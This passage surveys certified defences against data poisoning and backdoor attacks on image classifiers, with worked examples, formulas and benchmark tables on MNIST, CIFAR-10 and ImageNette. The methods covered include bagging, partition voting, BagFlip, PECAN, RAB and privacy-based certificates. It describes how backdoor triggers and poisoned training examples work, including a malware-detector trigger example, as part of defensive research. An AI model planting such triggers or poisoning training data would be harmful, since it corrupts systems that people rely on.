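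The clustering has already separated the digits, so the labels are needed only for the vote that decides which digit each group represents. An attacker who could add or alter images might disrupt the clustering, and the certificate does not cover that case.

### Voting by random subsamples

Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, is an older technique that trains many models, each on a random subsample of the dataset. The subsamples are drawn with replacement, so the same example can appear more than once in each. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, showed that ordinary bagging provides a certificate whatever the learning algorithm.

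Suppose the training set has n examples, each subsample has m, and the attacker replaces r examples. The chance that a subsample contains at least one of them is

q = 1 − (1 − r/n)ᵐ.

With 60,000 images and subsamples of 30, replacing 100 images gives q = 4.9 per cent. The other 95.1 per cent of subsamples are equally likely before and after the attack, so they are the overlap in the argument used for uniform noise. In the worst case, the leader's probability falls by q and the runner-up's rises by q, so the prediction can't change if the leader was ahead by more than 2q before the attack.

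Jia and colleagues call the largest r that passes this test the certified poisoning size. They count a replaced example as one change, whereas Levine and Feizi count it as two. The formulas differ slightly for insertions and deletions. The table uses the same 60,000 images and subsamples of 30, for a test image on which the leading class has at least 80 per cent of the votes and the runner-up at most 10 per cent.

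| What the attacker does | Worst effect on the votes | Certified poisoning size |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces examples | Leader loses votes, runner-up gains them | 855 |
| Inserts examples | New votes for the runner-up dilute the old ones | 1,070 |
| Deletes examples | Leader loses votes, but no new subsamples appear | 2,360 |

In the experiments, certified accuracy against an attacker free to mix all three was the same as against one who only replaced examples.

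Larger subsamples are more likely to contain poison. With subsamples of 100 images instead of 30, the same votes would certify only 257 replacements. In practice the votes would improve because each model would learn from more data, so the defender has to balance the two effects. Using 1,000 models, each trained on a subsample of 100 images, Jia and colleagues certified 91.1 per cent of MNIST test images as correct against 100 poisoned examples.

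They also proved that the certified poisoning size is tight, in the same sense as RAB's condition.

Sampling error matters much less here than it did for noise on pixels. With subsamples of 30, a unanimous vote by infinitely many models would certify 1,370 replacements, because with any more, over half of the subsamples would contain poison. A unanimous vote by 1,000 models certifies about 1,300.

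Jia and colleagues also compared bagging with the method of Wang, Cao and colleagues, which adds noise to pixels and labels, on the ones and sevens. At 50 poisoned examples, bagging had a certified accuracy of 96.95 per cent and the noise method had zero. The noise method could not have done better, because one replaced image can change 784 pixels and a label. It would need a radius of 785 to cover even one replacement, and 1,000 votes are far too few to certify a radius that large.

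### Certainty and 99.9 per cent confidence

Jia and colleagues' certificates hold with 99.9 per cent confidence for all 10,000 test images together, because they apply the Bonferroni correction.

Deep Partition Aggregation needs no confidence level because its 50 or 1,200 models are the whole classifier, so the defender can count the votes exactly. Bagging needs one because its certificate applies to the vote over every possible subsample, which the defender can only estimate from 1,000 models.

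Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) point out in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* that invalid certificates accumulate as a deployed classifier receives new inputs. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent per input, a million answers could include about 1,000 invalid certificates. To apply the Bonferroni correction, the defender would need to know in advance how many inputs there will be.

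A certificate that holds with certainty requires training to be exactly reproducible. If the same part of the training data could produce a different model on another run, a vote could change without any attack. Bagging also works with random training procedures.

The proof for disjoint parts has to assume that every poisoned example lands in a different part. Levine and Feizi calculated that, with 200 flipped labels among 60,000 and 50 labels per model, random subsamples would expose 15.4 per cent of the models to a flipped label and disjoint parts at most 16.7 per cent. The lead required for a certificate is therefore only slightly larger with disjoint parts, and there is no sampling error to subtract.

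### Getting more from the votes

Wang, Levine and Feizi's Finite Aggregation extends Deep Partition Aggregation by using each example to train several models. The defender splits the data into k × d pieces and trains k × d models, each on d pieces, with each piece going to d models. Each model therefore still trains on 1/k of the data, and each example still affects 1/k of the models.

The gain comes from knowing how those d models vote. If some of them already vote for the runner-up, the attacker gains nothing by controlling them. With the votes scaled to k models, one poisoned example reduces the lead by at most

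1 + (share of its d models voting for the leader) − (share voting for the runner-up).

This is never more than 2, the figure for disjoint parts. In the example with 32, 14 and 4 votes, the leader has 64 per cent of the votes and the runner-up 28 per cent. If every piece went to a typical mixture of models, each poisoned example would reduce the lead by 1.36 votes instead of 2, and the lead of 18 would withstand 13 changes instead of nine.

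Real pieces vary, and the proof has to assume that the attacker picks the most damaging ones, so the actual gains are smaller. On CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and d = 32, about 38 per cent of test images got a larger radius than the simpler formula gives for the same models, and the average increase among them was 1.18. This requires training 1,600 models instead of 50, but it doesn't reduce accuracy on clean data.

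*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) improves the certificates without training more models. A neural network scores every label, but a majority vote counts only each model's top choice. It therefore ignores how models that chose other labels score the two leading ones. In the paper's method, the first round selects the two labels with the most votes, and in the second every model votes for whichever of them it scores higher.

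If the four models that chose the third label all prefer the leader to the runner-up, the second round ends 36 to 14. The lead is now 22, enough to survive 11 changes instead of nine, provided the leader wins ties.

However, the attacker also has new ways to win, and the certificate has to cover all of them. He could eliminate the leader in the first round by getting two other labels past it, which takes 16 changes in this example. He could also take votes from the runner-up so that the third label reaches the second round and wins there. That would take at least 22 changes if the runner-up's 14 voters also prefer the leader to the third label. The smallest number of changes that might overturn the answer is 12 in this case, so the radius is 11. Rezaei and colleagues report the first number, so their figures are one higher than a radius.

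Accuracy on clean data may fall slightly, because the second round relies on models that chose neither finalist. Adding the run-off to Finite Aggregation still raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 4.7 percentage points. In some cases, a run-off among models trained on disjoint parts of the data beat Finite Aggregation with about one thirty-second of the training.

### One attack on the whole test set

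All of these radii are pointwise, meaning that each applies to a single test input. Certified accuracy combines them as if the attacker could poison the training set differently for each input, an assumption that Levine and Feizi state explicitly. A real attacker poisons the training set once, and that same poisoned set is used for every input.

Take seven models and three test images, with two possible labels and an attacker who can insert one example.

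| Model | Image A | Image B | Image C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | wrong |
| 2 | right | wrong | right |
| 3 | right | wrong | right |
| 4 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 5 | wrong | right | right |
| 6 | wrong | right | right |
| 7 | wrong | right | wrong |

Each image is classified correctly by four votes to three, so corrupting one model could overturn the result for any one image, and the certified accuracy at one insertion is zero. But no model is right about all three images, so whichever model the attacker corrupts, at least one image keeps its four correct votes. Accuracy under a single attack therefore can't fall below one third.

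A collective certificate uses this by finding the one attack that does the most damage to the whole test set. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) writes the search as an integer program. Each model has a variable that is 1 if the attacker corrupts that model and 0 otherwise. A constraint limits how many models the attacker can corrupt, and a solver looks for the choice that changes the most predictions. Subtracting the number of changed predictions from the size of the test set gives the collective counterpart of the certified rate. If the solver considers only the correctly classified inputs, the result is the collective counterpart of certified accuracy.

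The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Chen and colleagues therefore split the test set into small groups, solve each group separately and add up the losses. This assumes the attacker can choose a different attack for each group, so the guarantee is valid but not the best possible. With one input per group, the result is the same as the pointwise figure.

The experiments used two ten-class image datasets, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), and two simpler two-class datasets, Bank and Electricity. Each test set had 10,000 inputs. The table gives the results when the number of insertions and deletions is a fifth of the number of models.

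| Dataset | Models | Changes | Rate, pointwise | Rate, collective | Accuracy, pointwise | Accuracy, collective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 20 | 4 | 57.8% | 59.7% | 46.4% | 46.9% |
| Electricity | 20 | 4 | 94.6% | 96.1% | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 50 | 10 | 86.7% | 88.9% | 82.5% | 83.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 10 | 53.2% | 59.1% | 47.1% | 51.1% |

In these tests, the pointwise figures are only moderately pessimistic. Chen and colleagues explain that the number of possible attacks grows very quickly with the number of changes, so there is often one that overturns most of the vulnerable predictions at once. The gap is proportionally larger for small attacks. With one change on Electricity, the pointwise certificates leave 142 of the 10,000 predictions unprotected, but no single attack can change more than 85. Wang, Levine and Feizi made a similar comparison for one change on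 CIFAR-10 with 50 disjoint parts, and accuracy rose from 67.9 to 68.8 per cent.

Even the collective figures probably understate accuracy, because they are calculated as if one poisoned example let the attacker choose a model's answer to every test input.

Papers use conflicting names for the two measures. Wang, Levine and Feizi call the pointwise figure the "certified fraction" and reserve "certified accuracy" for the guarantee against a single attack. Only the pointwise radius helps against an attacker targeting one particular input, because a collective certificate guarantees how many predictions survive but not which ones.

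The solver also revealed a weakness in fixed random subsets. When Chen and colleagues trained 50 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10, each a fiftieth of the data, five changes were enough to leave nothing certified. About two dozen of the 50,000 images would land in six or more subsets by chance, so an attacker could reach more than half of the models by altering a few of these images. Hashing prevents this by limiting how many subsets each example can enter. In the version that Chen and colleagues recommend, subsets may overlap, but the defender builds them from several hash functions, each of which assigns an example to only one subset.

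### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Better voting rules and collective certificates raise the figures by a few percentage points. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose a limit on how much poison any defence could withstand. They conjecture that if even the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to classify an input accurately, no defence trained on N examples can tolerate more than a constant multiple of N/n poisoned ones. The conjecture doesn't specify the constant.

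Intuitively, a random sample of n examples from the poisoned set would then contain about one bad example, so a learner could no longer rely on getting n clean ones. Formally, for a single test input, an attacker who knows the true data distribution can reduce any learner to guessing by inserting and deleting, on average, a number of examples proportional to N/n. This result excludes learners that ignore their training data, such as a classifier that always answers 7.

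If the conjecture is true, Deep Partition Aggregation and Finite Aggregation are already as good as possible up to a constant factor. Splitting N training examples into parts of n gives N/n models, each with one vote. The radius is half the leading class's lead, so it is proportional to N/n whenever that lead is a fixed share of the votes. The way to strengthen the defence is then to find a base learner that needs less data, so that the defender can use more parts.

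Wang, Levine and Feizi tried this with data augmentation, a standard technique that trains a model on automatically altered copies of each image. With stronger augmentation, a CIFAR-10 model needed only half as many images to reach the same accuracy. They doubled the number of parts, and the attack size the vote could withstand at a similar certified accuracy roughly doubled. On a dataset of German traffic signs, that attack size more than tripled.

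The proofs cover only special cases. In one, the learner can already group inputs by class and only has to learn the name of each of the k classes. This takes about k examples, and an attacker can defeat any learner by altering a number of examples proportional to N/k, which is roughly the number in each class. In another, the inputs' labels are unrelated to one another, so the learner must memorise each one, and the same relation holds with the number of distinct inputs in place of k.

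Wang, Levine and Feizi also count a third case as proven, in which each class forms a round Gaussian cloud of points. They show that a learner in this case needs at least a certain number of examples, and that poisoning a matching fraction of the data defeats the learner. A complete proof would also have to show that some learner succeeds with that few examples. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) lists only the class-naming and memorising cases as rigorously proven. It adds that the conjecture may overestimate the power of attackers who want to lower overall accuracy, because different test inputs may require different poison, which is the pointwise problem again.

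The formal statement also seems to need a condition on noisy labels. Suppose there are a million identical examples, 51 per cent labelled A and the rest B. A learner needs about 4,100 of them to identify the more common label with 90 per cent probability, so N/n is about 244. But if the learner counts all the labels, A leads by 20,000, and an attacker has to insert or delete about 20,000 examples to cancel that lead. That is about 82 times N/n. If the share of A were 50.1 per cent, the ratio would be about 820. The ratio keeps growing as the labels get closer to an even split, so no single constant factor could cover every case.

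## Certificates that limit training data and test input together

A backdoor attacker changes both the training data and the test input. Bagging, partition voting and RAB hold the test input fixed, so they don't guarantee the label the image would have got without its trigger. Certificates against evasion attacks cover changes to the test input but not to the training data, so they can prove that a poisoned model's wrong answer is stable.

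A separate poisoning certificate and evasion certificate don't together cover an attack that changes both the training data and the test input. Suppose the defender has a poisoned training set and a triggered image. A poisoning certificate shows that a model trained on the clean data would give the triggered image the same label. To account for the trigger as well, the defender would need an evasion certificate for that clean model, but the defender doesn't have that model. Starting with the trigger fails too, because the next step needs a poisoning certificate for the clean image, which the defender also lacks.

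A joint certificate covers changes to the training data and to the test input in one proof. Rose and Oprea write their four limits on the attacker as (m, ε_f, ε_l, ε_te). The attacker can alter at most m training examples, where ε_f and ε_l limit the changes to each example's features and label, and ε_te limits the change to the test input.

*BagFlip* gives an example from malware detection. The attacker adds a particular line of code to some harmless programs in the training set, so the detector learns to associate that line with harmless programs. The attacker then adds the line to malware. In this attack, m is the number of altered programs, ε_l is zero, and ε_f and ε_te both depend on how many features the line changes.

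Wang, Cao and colleagues' certificate also covers changes to the training data and the test input together, but it counts them all towards a single limit. One changed pixel in each of 60 training images and one in the test image would count as 61 changes, far beyond the radius of 2 that they certified. With separate limits, a proof can use the fact that few training images change and that each of those changes only slightly.

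### Random bags and random flips

BagFlip combines bagging with the flipping noise that Wang, Cao and colleagues used. The defender draws a random bag of training examples, flips some of their pixels at random, trains a model on them and runs the model on a test image with the same kind of noise. If the attacker may change labels, the defender adds noise to the labels too.

The certified radius is the number of poisoned training examples. Before computing it, the defender chooses a limit, s, on how many values the attacker may change in each example, with a changed label counting as one value. The same s limits the number of changed pixels in the test image. If the two limits should differ, the defender must use the larger one for both.

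The bags help because most of them contain no poisoned images. In an example with two classes of black-and-white images, the noise keeps each pixel with probability 0.9. The training set has 60,000 images, each bag holds 100, and the attacker has changed one pixel in each of 60 training images and one in the test image. About 90.5 per cent of bags contain no poisoned image, so only the changed test pixel matters for them. Another 9.1 per cent contain one, which makes two changed pixels including the one in the test image, and the remaining 0.5 per cent contain more.

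Applying the earlier derivation for flipped pixels to these groups gives a threshold of 95.2 per cent of the votes. The threshold would be 94.4 per cent with clean training data and one changed test pixel, so the 60 poisoned images raise it by less than one percentage point.

The full calculation covers a huge number of possible noisy bags, so *BagFlip* groups them by how many poisoned examples they contain and by how much closer they are to the attacker's data than to the original. As in the earlier derivation, the attack changes the probability of every outcome in a group by the same factor. The number of groups grows in proportion to k²d, for bags of k examples with d features each. Some of the probabilities are too small for ordinary floating-point numbers, so the program uses exact fractions.

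Rose and Oprea found a shorter calculation that gives the same certificates. The amount of computation depends on the number of changed features instead of the total number. They also point out that BagFlip's proof is slightly conservative, because its worst-case classifier can depend on which training examples went into the bag. A real learning algorithm receives only the noisy examples, so the smoothed classifier may be more robust than the certificate shows.

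### Checking each model against triggers

BagFlip's noise makes the training data harder to learn from, and its certificates are probabilistic. *PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) avoids both problems by adding an evasion check to partition voting, where each network learns from a separate part of the training data. For every test input, an existing evasion certifier tries to prove that each network would give the same label to any version of the input the attacker could produce.

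The networks vote as usual, but only proven votes count as safe. Let N₁ be the number of proven votes for the leading label, N₂ the number for the runner-up, and N₃ the number of networks for which the proof failed. The certified radius is

(N₁ − N₂ − N₃ − t) ÷ 2, rounded down,

where t again allows for ties. The formula assumes that a trigger could turn every unproven vote into a vote for the runner-up. If the result before halving is negative, there is no certificate at all. A radius of 0 means that the answer is safe from triggers but not from any poisoning.

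The earlier vote of 32, 14 and 4 among 50 models had a radius of 9 when the leader wins ties. If the evasion check fails for four of the leader's votes and two of the runner-up's, then N₁ is 28, N₂ is 12 and N₃ is 6, and the radius falls to 5. The whole reduction comes from the leader's four unproven votes, which the trigger could move to the runner-up. The runner-up's unproven votes do not reduce the radius, because the calculation already counts them against the leader.

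The formula needs a correction when there are several rival labels, because Zhang and colleagues choose the runner-up by counting all votes, proven or not. Suppose the leader has 27 proven votes, the runner-up has 12 unproven ones, and a third label has 11 proven ones. The formula gives 27 − 0 − 12 = 15, and so a radius of 7. But a trigger could move the 12 unproven votes to the third label, which would then trail 27 to 23, and poisoning three parts would make it win. Choosing the rival with the most proven votes instead gives a radius of 2 at most. Such vote counts are probably rare, but a certificate must hold for them too.

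PECAN's evasion check uses CROWN-IBP, which calculates bounds on a network's outputs over all permitted inputs, without random noise or repeated training. These bounds overestimate what a trigger can do, more so in deeper and more complex networks. Zhang and colleagues therefore use simple four-layer networks even for CIFAR-10, whereas BagFlip can use a more accurate image-recognition network. They also train the networks in a way that tightens the bounds. In their comparison, computing certificates took seconds with PECAN and hours with BagFlip.

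PECAN's guarantee also applies when the defender has only a poisoned training set and a triggered input. If the attack stayed within the stated limits, a certified prediction is the same as the one PECAN would have made from the clean versions.

### Combining guarantees through differential privacy

Another way to build a joint certificate is to randomise training and testing separately, then combine the guarantees for each using rules from differential privacy. Differential privacy was developed to protect people whose records appear in a dataset. It ensures that adding or removing a record has little effect on the probability of any output, which also limits the effect of a poisoned record.

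A common form of the guarantee uses two numbers, ε and δ. The probability of any set of outputs on the original data is at most e^ε times its probability on the altered data, plus δ. A larger ε usually allows a smaller δ. The privacy profile, δ(ε), gives the smallest valid δ for each ε.

This leads directly to a certificate. If the top label has a share p of the votes before the attack, its share afterwards is at least

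(p − δ(ε)) ÷ e^ε.

The inequality holds for every ε, so the defender uses whichever value gives the largest result. With two classes, the prediction is safe if the result is above one half. With more classes, the defender also needs an upper bound on the runner-up's share.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2026) uses privacy profiles because they can be combined numerically even when training and testing use different kinds of randomness. Some earlier work described each step by a single (ε, δ) pair, which loses information when the steps are combined.

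Partition voting gives a simple example. Instead of counting all N models, imagine picking one at random for each vote and adding noise to the test image. If the attacker has altered R parts of the training data, there is a probability of R/N of picking an affected model, and the proof assumes the worst about its answer. Otherwise the attacker can influence the vote only through the test image. If the test noise has profile δ_b(ε), the combined profile is

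δ(ε) = R/N + (1 − R/N) δ_b(ε).

Suppose there are 100 parts, two classes, and Gaussian test noise with σ = 0.5. The table gives the share of votes the top label needs, ignoring sampling error.

| What the attacker changes | Vote share required |
|---|---|
| 10 parts of the training data | 60.0% |
| The test image, by a length of up to 0.5 | 84.1% |
| Both | 88.6% |

The first row matches ordinary partition voting, where a 60-to-40 lead can survive ten changed votes if the leader wins ties. Most of the increase in the last row comes from the test image, because the attacker can alter it for every vote but affects only a tenth of the trained models.

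Saxena and colleagues count a replaced example as one change in this formula. Rose and Oprea note that, with hashing, one replacement can affect two parts. Ten affected parts may therefore mean only five replaced images.

Saxena and colleagues trained the models on images with the same amount of noise as they added in testing. This helps the models recognise noisy test images, but the certificate doesn't depend on this training.

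They also apply the method to DP-SGD, a standard procedure for private training. At each step, it selects a random batch of examples, limits the length of each example's gradient and adds Gaussian noise to their sum. As in Abstract Gradient Training, limiting the gradients lets the certificate cover a given number of altered examples, however much each one changes. Adding noise to the test image extends the certificate to backdoors.

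For a total of R insertions and deletions, the method does R + 1 calculations, one for each possible mixture, from R insertions and no deletions to no insertions and R deletions. The guarantee is the weakest result, which is still stronger than the guarantee from a single profile covering every mixture. The defender also has to train many models to estimate the votes, and the noise in each training step can reduce the models' accuracy. An earlier method used a looser accounting of DP-SGD's privacy, which Saxena and colleagues also dispute.

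### Measuring the change with f-divergences

Rose and Oprea add noise to the data without changing the learning algorithm. Their framework combines bags of training examples with noise on pixels, labels and the test image. The pixel noise can be Gaussian, uniform, Laplace or random flipping.

To compare the noisy data before and after an attack, they use f-divergences. Let Q be the distribution of the noisy data before the attack and P the distribution after it. For each possible noisy dataset, take the ratio u of its probability under P to its probability under Q. An f-divergence is then

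D_f(P‖Q) = the average of f(u) over draws from Q,

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. If the attack has no effect, u is always 1 and the divergence is zero.

The choice of f determines how the difference is measured. With f(u) = ½|u − 1|, it is the total variation distance, the largest amount by which the attack can change the probability of any event. With f(u) = u ln u, it is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which Rosenfeld and colleagues used for flipped labels. The hockey-stick divergence counts only the part of u above a chosen threshold β. When β is at least 1, this divergence equals the privacy profile, with β = e^ε.

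Any of these divergences can give a valid certificate. The hockey-stick divergences for all thresholds together give the strongest certificate possible from the vote shares alone, if they are calculated exactly.

There are about 10⁴⁷⁸ ways to draw a bag of 100 images from 60,000, with replacement and in order, which is too many to calculate the divergence for each one separately. But the divergence for the whole mixture cannot exceed the average of the divergences for the individual bags. For a given limit on each image, the worst divergence for a bag depends only on how many poisoned images it contains. Bags with the same number can therefore share one calculation, which leaves 101 groups, from 0 to 100 poisoned images.

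### A worked example with 60 poisoned images

Suppose the attacker has altered 60 of the 60,000 training images without changing the test image. The probability that a bag of 100 contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 60/60,000)¹⁰⁰ = 9.52 per cent.

Plain bagging treats every such bag as lost, so it can certify a prediction only if the leader is ahead of the runner-up by more than twice this amount, or 0.19.

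Now add Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 to every pixel in the bag, and suppose that the attacker can change each poisoned image by a length of at most 1. That is enough to turn one pixel from black to white. If a bag contains s poisoned images, their combined length is at most √s, and the total variation distance is

2Φ(√s ÷ 2σ) − 1.

For one poisoned image the distance is 0.683, so the attack can change at most 68.3 per cent of the probability within that group. The last column of the table shows each group's share of the bags multiplied by its distance.

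| Poisoned images in the bag | Share of bags | Total variation distance | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.48% | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 9.06% | 0.683 | 6.18% |
| 2 | 0.45% | 0.843 | 0.38% |
| 3 or more | 0.02% | about 0.92 | 0.01% |
| All bags | 100% | | 6.6% |

The required gap is twice the total, or about 0.13. With two classes, this lowers the threshold for the leading class from 59.5 to 56.6 per cent. The noise hides some of the difference between a poisoned image and the original, so the certificate no longer has to treat a bag that contains a poisoned image as fully corrupted.

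The noise also makes the digits harder to learn. In this example it lowers the required gap by 0.06, so it helps only if it reduces the actual gap by less than that. In Rose and Oprea's experiments, plain bagging always had higher accuracy when there was no attack to guard against.

A trigger on the test image makes the certificate much harder to obtain. If the attacker can also change the test image by a length of 1, even a bag with no poisoned images has a distance of 0.683. The average over all bags rises to about 0.70, so the total variation certificate would require a gap of 1.40, which is impossible.

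The hockey-stick divergences still allow a certificate. With two classes, it requires 98.1 per cent of the votes, compared with 97.7 per cent if the attacker changes only the test image. Bagging makes the 60 poisoned training images almost harmless in this calculation, but it can't reduce the effect of a change to the test image. Stronger noise lowers the threshold, which can help if the votes remain consistent. With σ = 1, the threshold for the test trigger alone would be 84.1 per cent. Rose and Oprea used σ = 0.75 and σ = 1, with bags of 300 images, in their backdoor experiments on MNIST.

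RAB has no bagging, so it would need much more noise. If 60 training images each change by a length of 1, the combined change has a length of √60, or about 7.7. With 1,000 models, even a unanimous vote can certify a change of at most 2.46σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, so σ would have to exceed 3.1. Black and white pixels differ by only 1, so very little of the digits would remain visible.

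### From a radius to a region

The certified number of poisoned images depends on how much the attacker may change each one. Suppose the leader has 60 per cent of the votes and the runner-up 40 per cent, with the same bags of 100 images and σ = 0.5. If the attacker leaves the test image unchanged, the total variation certificate gives the following limits.

| Largest change to each poisoned image | Poisoned images certified |
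|---|---|
| 0.5 | 171 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 66 |
| No limit | 63 |

The first three rows assume that the same votes remain after the defender adds noise. Once the attacker can change each image by 2, limiting the change adds only three poisoned images to the certified number. Rose and Oprea found the same pattern on MNIST with these settings. The certified number was substantially larger than for plain bagging when changes had length 1, but almost the same when they had length 2.

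They therefore replace the single radius with a robustness region, the set of combinations of the four limits for which the prediction cannot change. Each row of the table describes a point near the region's edge, with the label limit and the test-image limit both zero. Allowing a larger change to the test image would usually reduce the certified number of poisoned images, and if the change were large enough, no combination of the other limits would remain in the region.

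The noise has to suit the way the attacker's changes are measured. BagFlip's flips protect against attacks on a limited number of pixels. Limiting the length of a faint pattern doesn't limit the number of pixels it changes, so BagFlip can certify no more than plain bagging against such a pattern. When changes were limited by length, Rose and Oprea generally got the best results from Gaussian noise. Uniform noise was competitive when they limited the sum of the absolute changes and the attacker had poisoned less than about 1.2 per cent of the data.

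A reported radius is how far one limit can increase while the others stay fixed. The table lists what each of the main methods counts towards its radius and what other changes it allows.

| Method | What the radius counts | Change to each training example | Labels | Test input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Cao and colleagues | Changed pixels and labels in total | Part of the total | Part of the total | Part of the total |
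| Rosenfeld and colleagues | Flipped labels | None to the features | May change | Fixed |
| Weber and colleagues | Combined length of training triggers | Part of the combined length | Unchanged | Fixed |
| Jia and colleagues | Altered examples | Any | May change | Fixed |
| *BagFlip* | Altered examples | Up to s values | Part of s | Up to s pixels |
| Zhang and colleagues | Inserted or deleted examples | Any | May change | Up to a limit set beforehand |

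A curve of certified accuracy against the number of poisoned examples therefore holds for only one setting of the other limits. If a BagFlip curve allows one changed pixel per image, the curve for ten changed pixels can be no higher and may be much lower. Two curves that appear to count the same thing can also use different units. Zhang and colleagues count a replaced example twice, as Levine and Feizi do, so they halve their radius before comparing it with BagFlip's.

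## Benchmark experiments: the certified accuracy reached so far

Published certificates cover changes ranging from two pixels to 45.8 per cent of the training labels, mainly because they assume very different attackers. Where possible, the table gives the main results as a share of the training set.

| Defence | Training data | Base models | What the attacker may do | Certified radius | Share of training set | Certified accuracy |
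|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and Feizi | Ones and sevens, 13,007 | 13,007, one label each | Flip labels | 5,952 | 45.8% | 95.5% |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | Ones and sevens, 13,007 | Least-squares regression | Flip labels | 2,000 | 15.4% | 63.8% |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | MNIST, 60,000 | Least-squares regression | Flip labels | 100 | 0.17% | 52.1% |
| Jia and colleagues | MNIST, 60,000 | 1,000 networks | Replace, add or delete examples | 100 | 0.17% | 91.1% |
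| Levine and Feizi | MNIST, 60,000 | 1,200 networks | Add or delete examples | 448 | 0.75% | 50% |
| Levine and Feizi | CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 50 networks | Add or delete examples | 9 | 0.018% | 50% |
| Chen and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 50 networks | Add or delete examples, in one attack on the whole test set | 10 | 0.020% | 51.1% |
| Wang, Cao and colleagues | Ones and sevens, 100 | 10,000 two-layer networks | Change pixels and labels, including test pixels | 2 | Not comparable | 36% |
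| Weber and colleagues | MNIST, 60 | 1,000 pretrained networks | Add triggers of length 0.1 to training images | About 6 images | 10% | 23.5%, only on inputs that fooled an undefended model |
| Rose and Oprea | Ones and sevens, 13,007 | 10,000 small convolutional networks | Change training images and the test image by a length of up to 1 | 260 images | 2% | Over 45% |

Some pairs of rows can be compared because one attacker can do everything the other can, but the last column as a whole is not a ranking. An attacker who can replace 100 MNIST images can also flip 100 labels, so Jia and colleagues' 91.1 per cent also holds for the attack against which Rosenfeld and colleagues certified 52.1 per cent. Bagging, the method Jia and colleagues used, therefore gave the better result against a stronger attacker. Part of the difference may come from the base models, since bagging used neural networks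 and Rosenfeld and colleagues used a linear formula.

The rows for Levine and Feizi show that photographs are much harder to certify than digits. They certified half of the test images against changes to 0.75 per cent of the training set for MNIST but only 0.018 per cent for CIFAR-10, about a fortieth as much. A network needs more photographs than digits to learn the task, so the defender has to divide the training set into fewer parts and gets fewer votes. Refinements to partition voting have not closed this gap. Finite Aggregation certified the CIFAR-10 images that benefited against an average of 1.18 more changes, about 0.002 per cent of the training set.

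The poisoned share of the training set is a natural unit for bagging, because the chance that a bag contains poison depends on that share and the size of the bag. It is also reasonable for partition voting if each part stays the same size when the dataset grows. It can be misleading for RAB, because the certificate depends on the combined length of the triggers and not on the percentage of images poisoned. Six poisoned images are 10 per cent of the 60 that Weber and colleagues used for fine-tuning, but 0.01 per cent of MNIST.

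### One attack in several units

Suppose an attacker turns one black pixel white in 60 of the 60,000 MNIST training images and relabels them, and later turns the same pixel white in a test image. Each method measures this attack differently.

| Method | Size of the attack | What the experiments certified |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Cao and colleagues | 121 changed values | 2 changed values |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | Not covered, because pixels change | Flipped labels only |
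| Weber and colleagues | Combined length of 7.7, with the false labels left in place | Length of at most 1.23 |
| Levine and Feizi | 120 insertions and deletions | 448 for half of the test images |
| Jia and colleagues | 60 replaced images | 100 for 91.1% of the test images |
| Rose and Oprea | 60 images, with separate limits for pixels, labels and the test image | Changed labels or a changed test image, but not both at once |

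The two methods that count whole examples easily cover the poisoning, but they hold the test image fixed, so the white pixel could still mislead a cleanly trained model. This may be a minor concern for a single pixel but could be a serious one for a larger trigger.

A large certified radius in one unit can therefore be useless against an attack that a smaller radius in another unit covers. The certificate against 5,952 label flips in the first table does not cover this attack, because the attacker also changes pixels.

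### The RAB benchmark

Weber and colleagues provided the first broad set of certified accuracies for backdoors. They fine-tuned pretrained networks on 0.1 per cent of the training data for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on 1 per cent for ImageNette. In the table, "ordinary accuracy" is accuracy on images without triggers. The last three columns cover only triggered test images that fooled a network trained without a defence.

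| Dataset and trigger | Ordinary accuracy, undefended | Ordinary accuracy, RAB | Triggered: RAB correct | Triggered: RAB certified | Triggered: best other defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one pixel | 92.7% | 92.6% | 41.2% | 23.5% | 64.3% |
| MNIST, four pixels | 92.7% | 92.6% | 40.7% | 24.1% | 56.9% |
| MNIST, blended | 92.9% | 92.6% | 39.6% | 23.1% | 63.6% |
| CIFAR-10, one pixel | 59.9% | 56.7% | 42.9% | 24.5% | 31.4% |
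| CIFAR-10, four pixels | 59.4% | 56.8% | 42.8% | 24.1% | 31.4% |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 60.5% | 56.8% | 42.8% | 24.1% | 28.0% |
| ImageNette, one pixel | 93.0% | 91.6% | 38.6% | 15.9% | 47.8% |
| ImageNette, four pixels | 93.7% | 91.5% | 38.4% | 12.6% | 54.2% |
| ImageNette, blended | 94.8% | 91.8% | 29.9% | 9.2% | 46.3% |

If a one-pixel trigger fooled the undefended network on 1,000 of 10,000 test digits, the 23.5 per cent would mean 235 certified digits. The figure would exclude the other 9,000, though RAB might well certify most of them. The ImageNette figures are also far below the roughly 80 per cent that RAB certified at small radii. Different radii or a different choice of test images could explain the gap.

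The selected images seem to be difficult. RAB classifies 92.6 per cent of ordinary digits correctly but only about 40 per cent of the triggered ones, although a trigger of length 0.1 is tiny compared with the noise. On MNIST, if the attack altered six training images, 69 per cent of the votes would be enough for a certificate. RAB classified 41.2 per cent of the images correctly, but only 23.5 per cent were both correct and certified, so the votes were often split on the other correct ones. The undefended network may also have had low confidence on many of these digits, which would help to explain why such a faint trigger changed its predictions.

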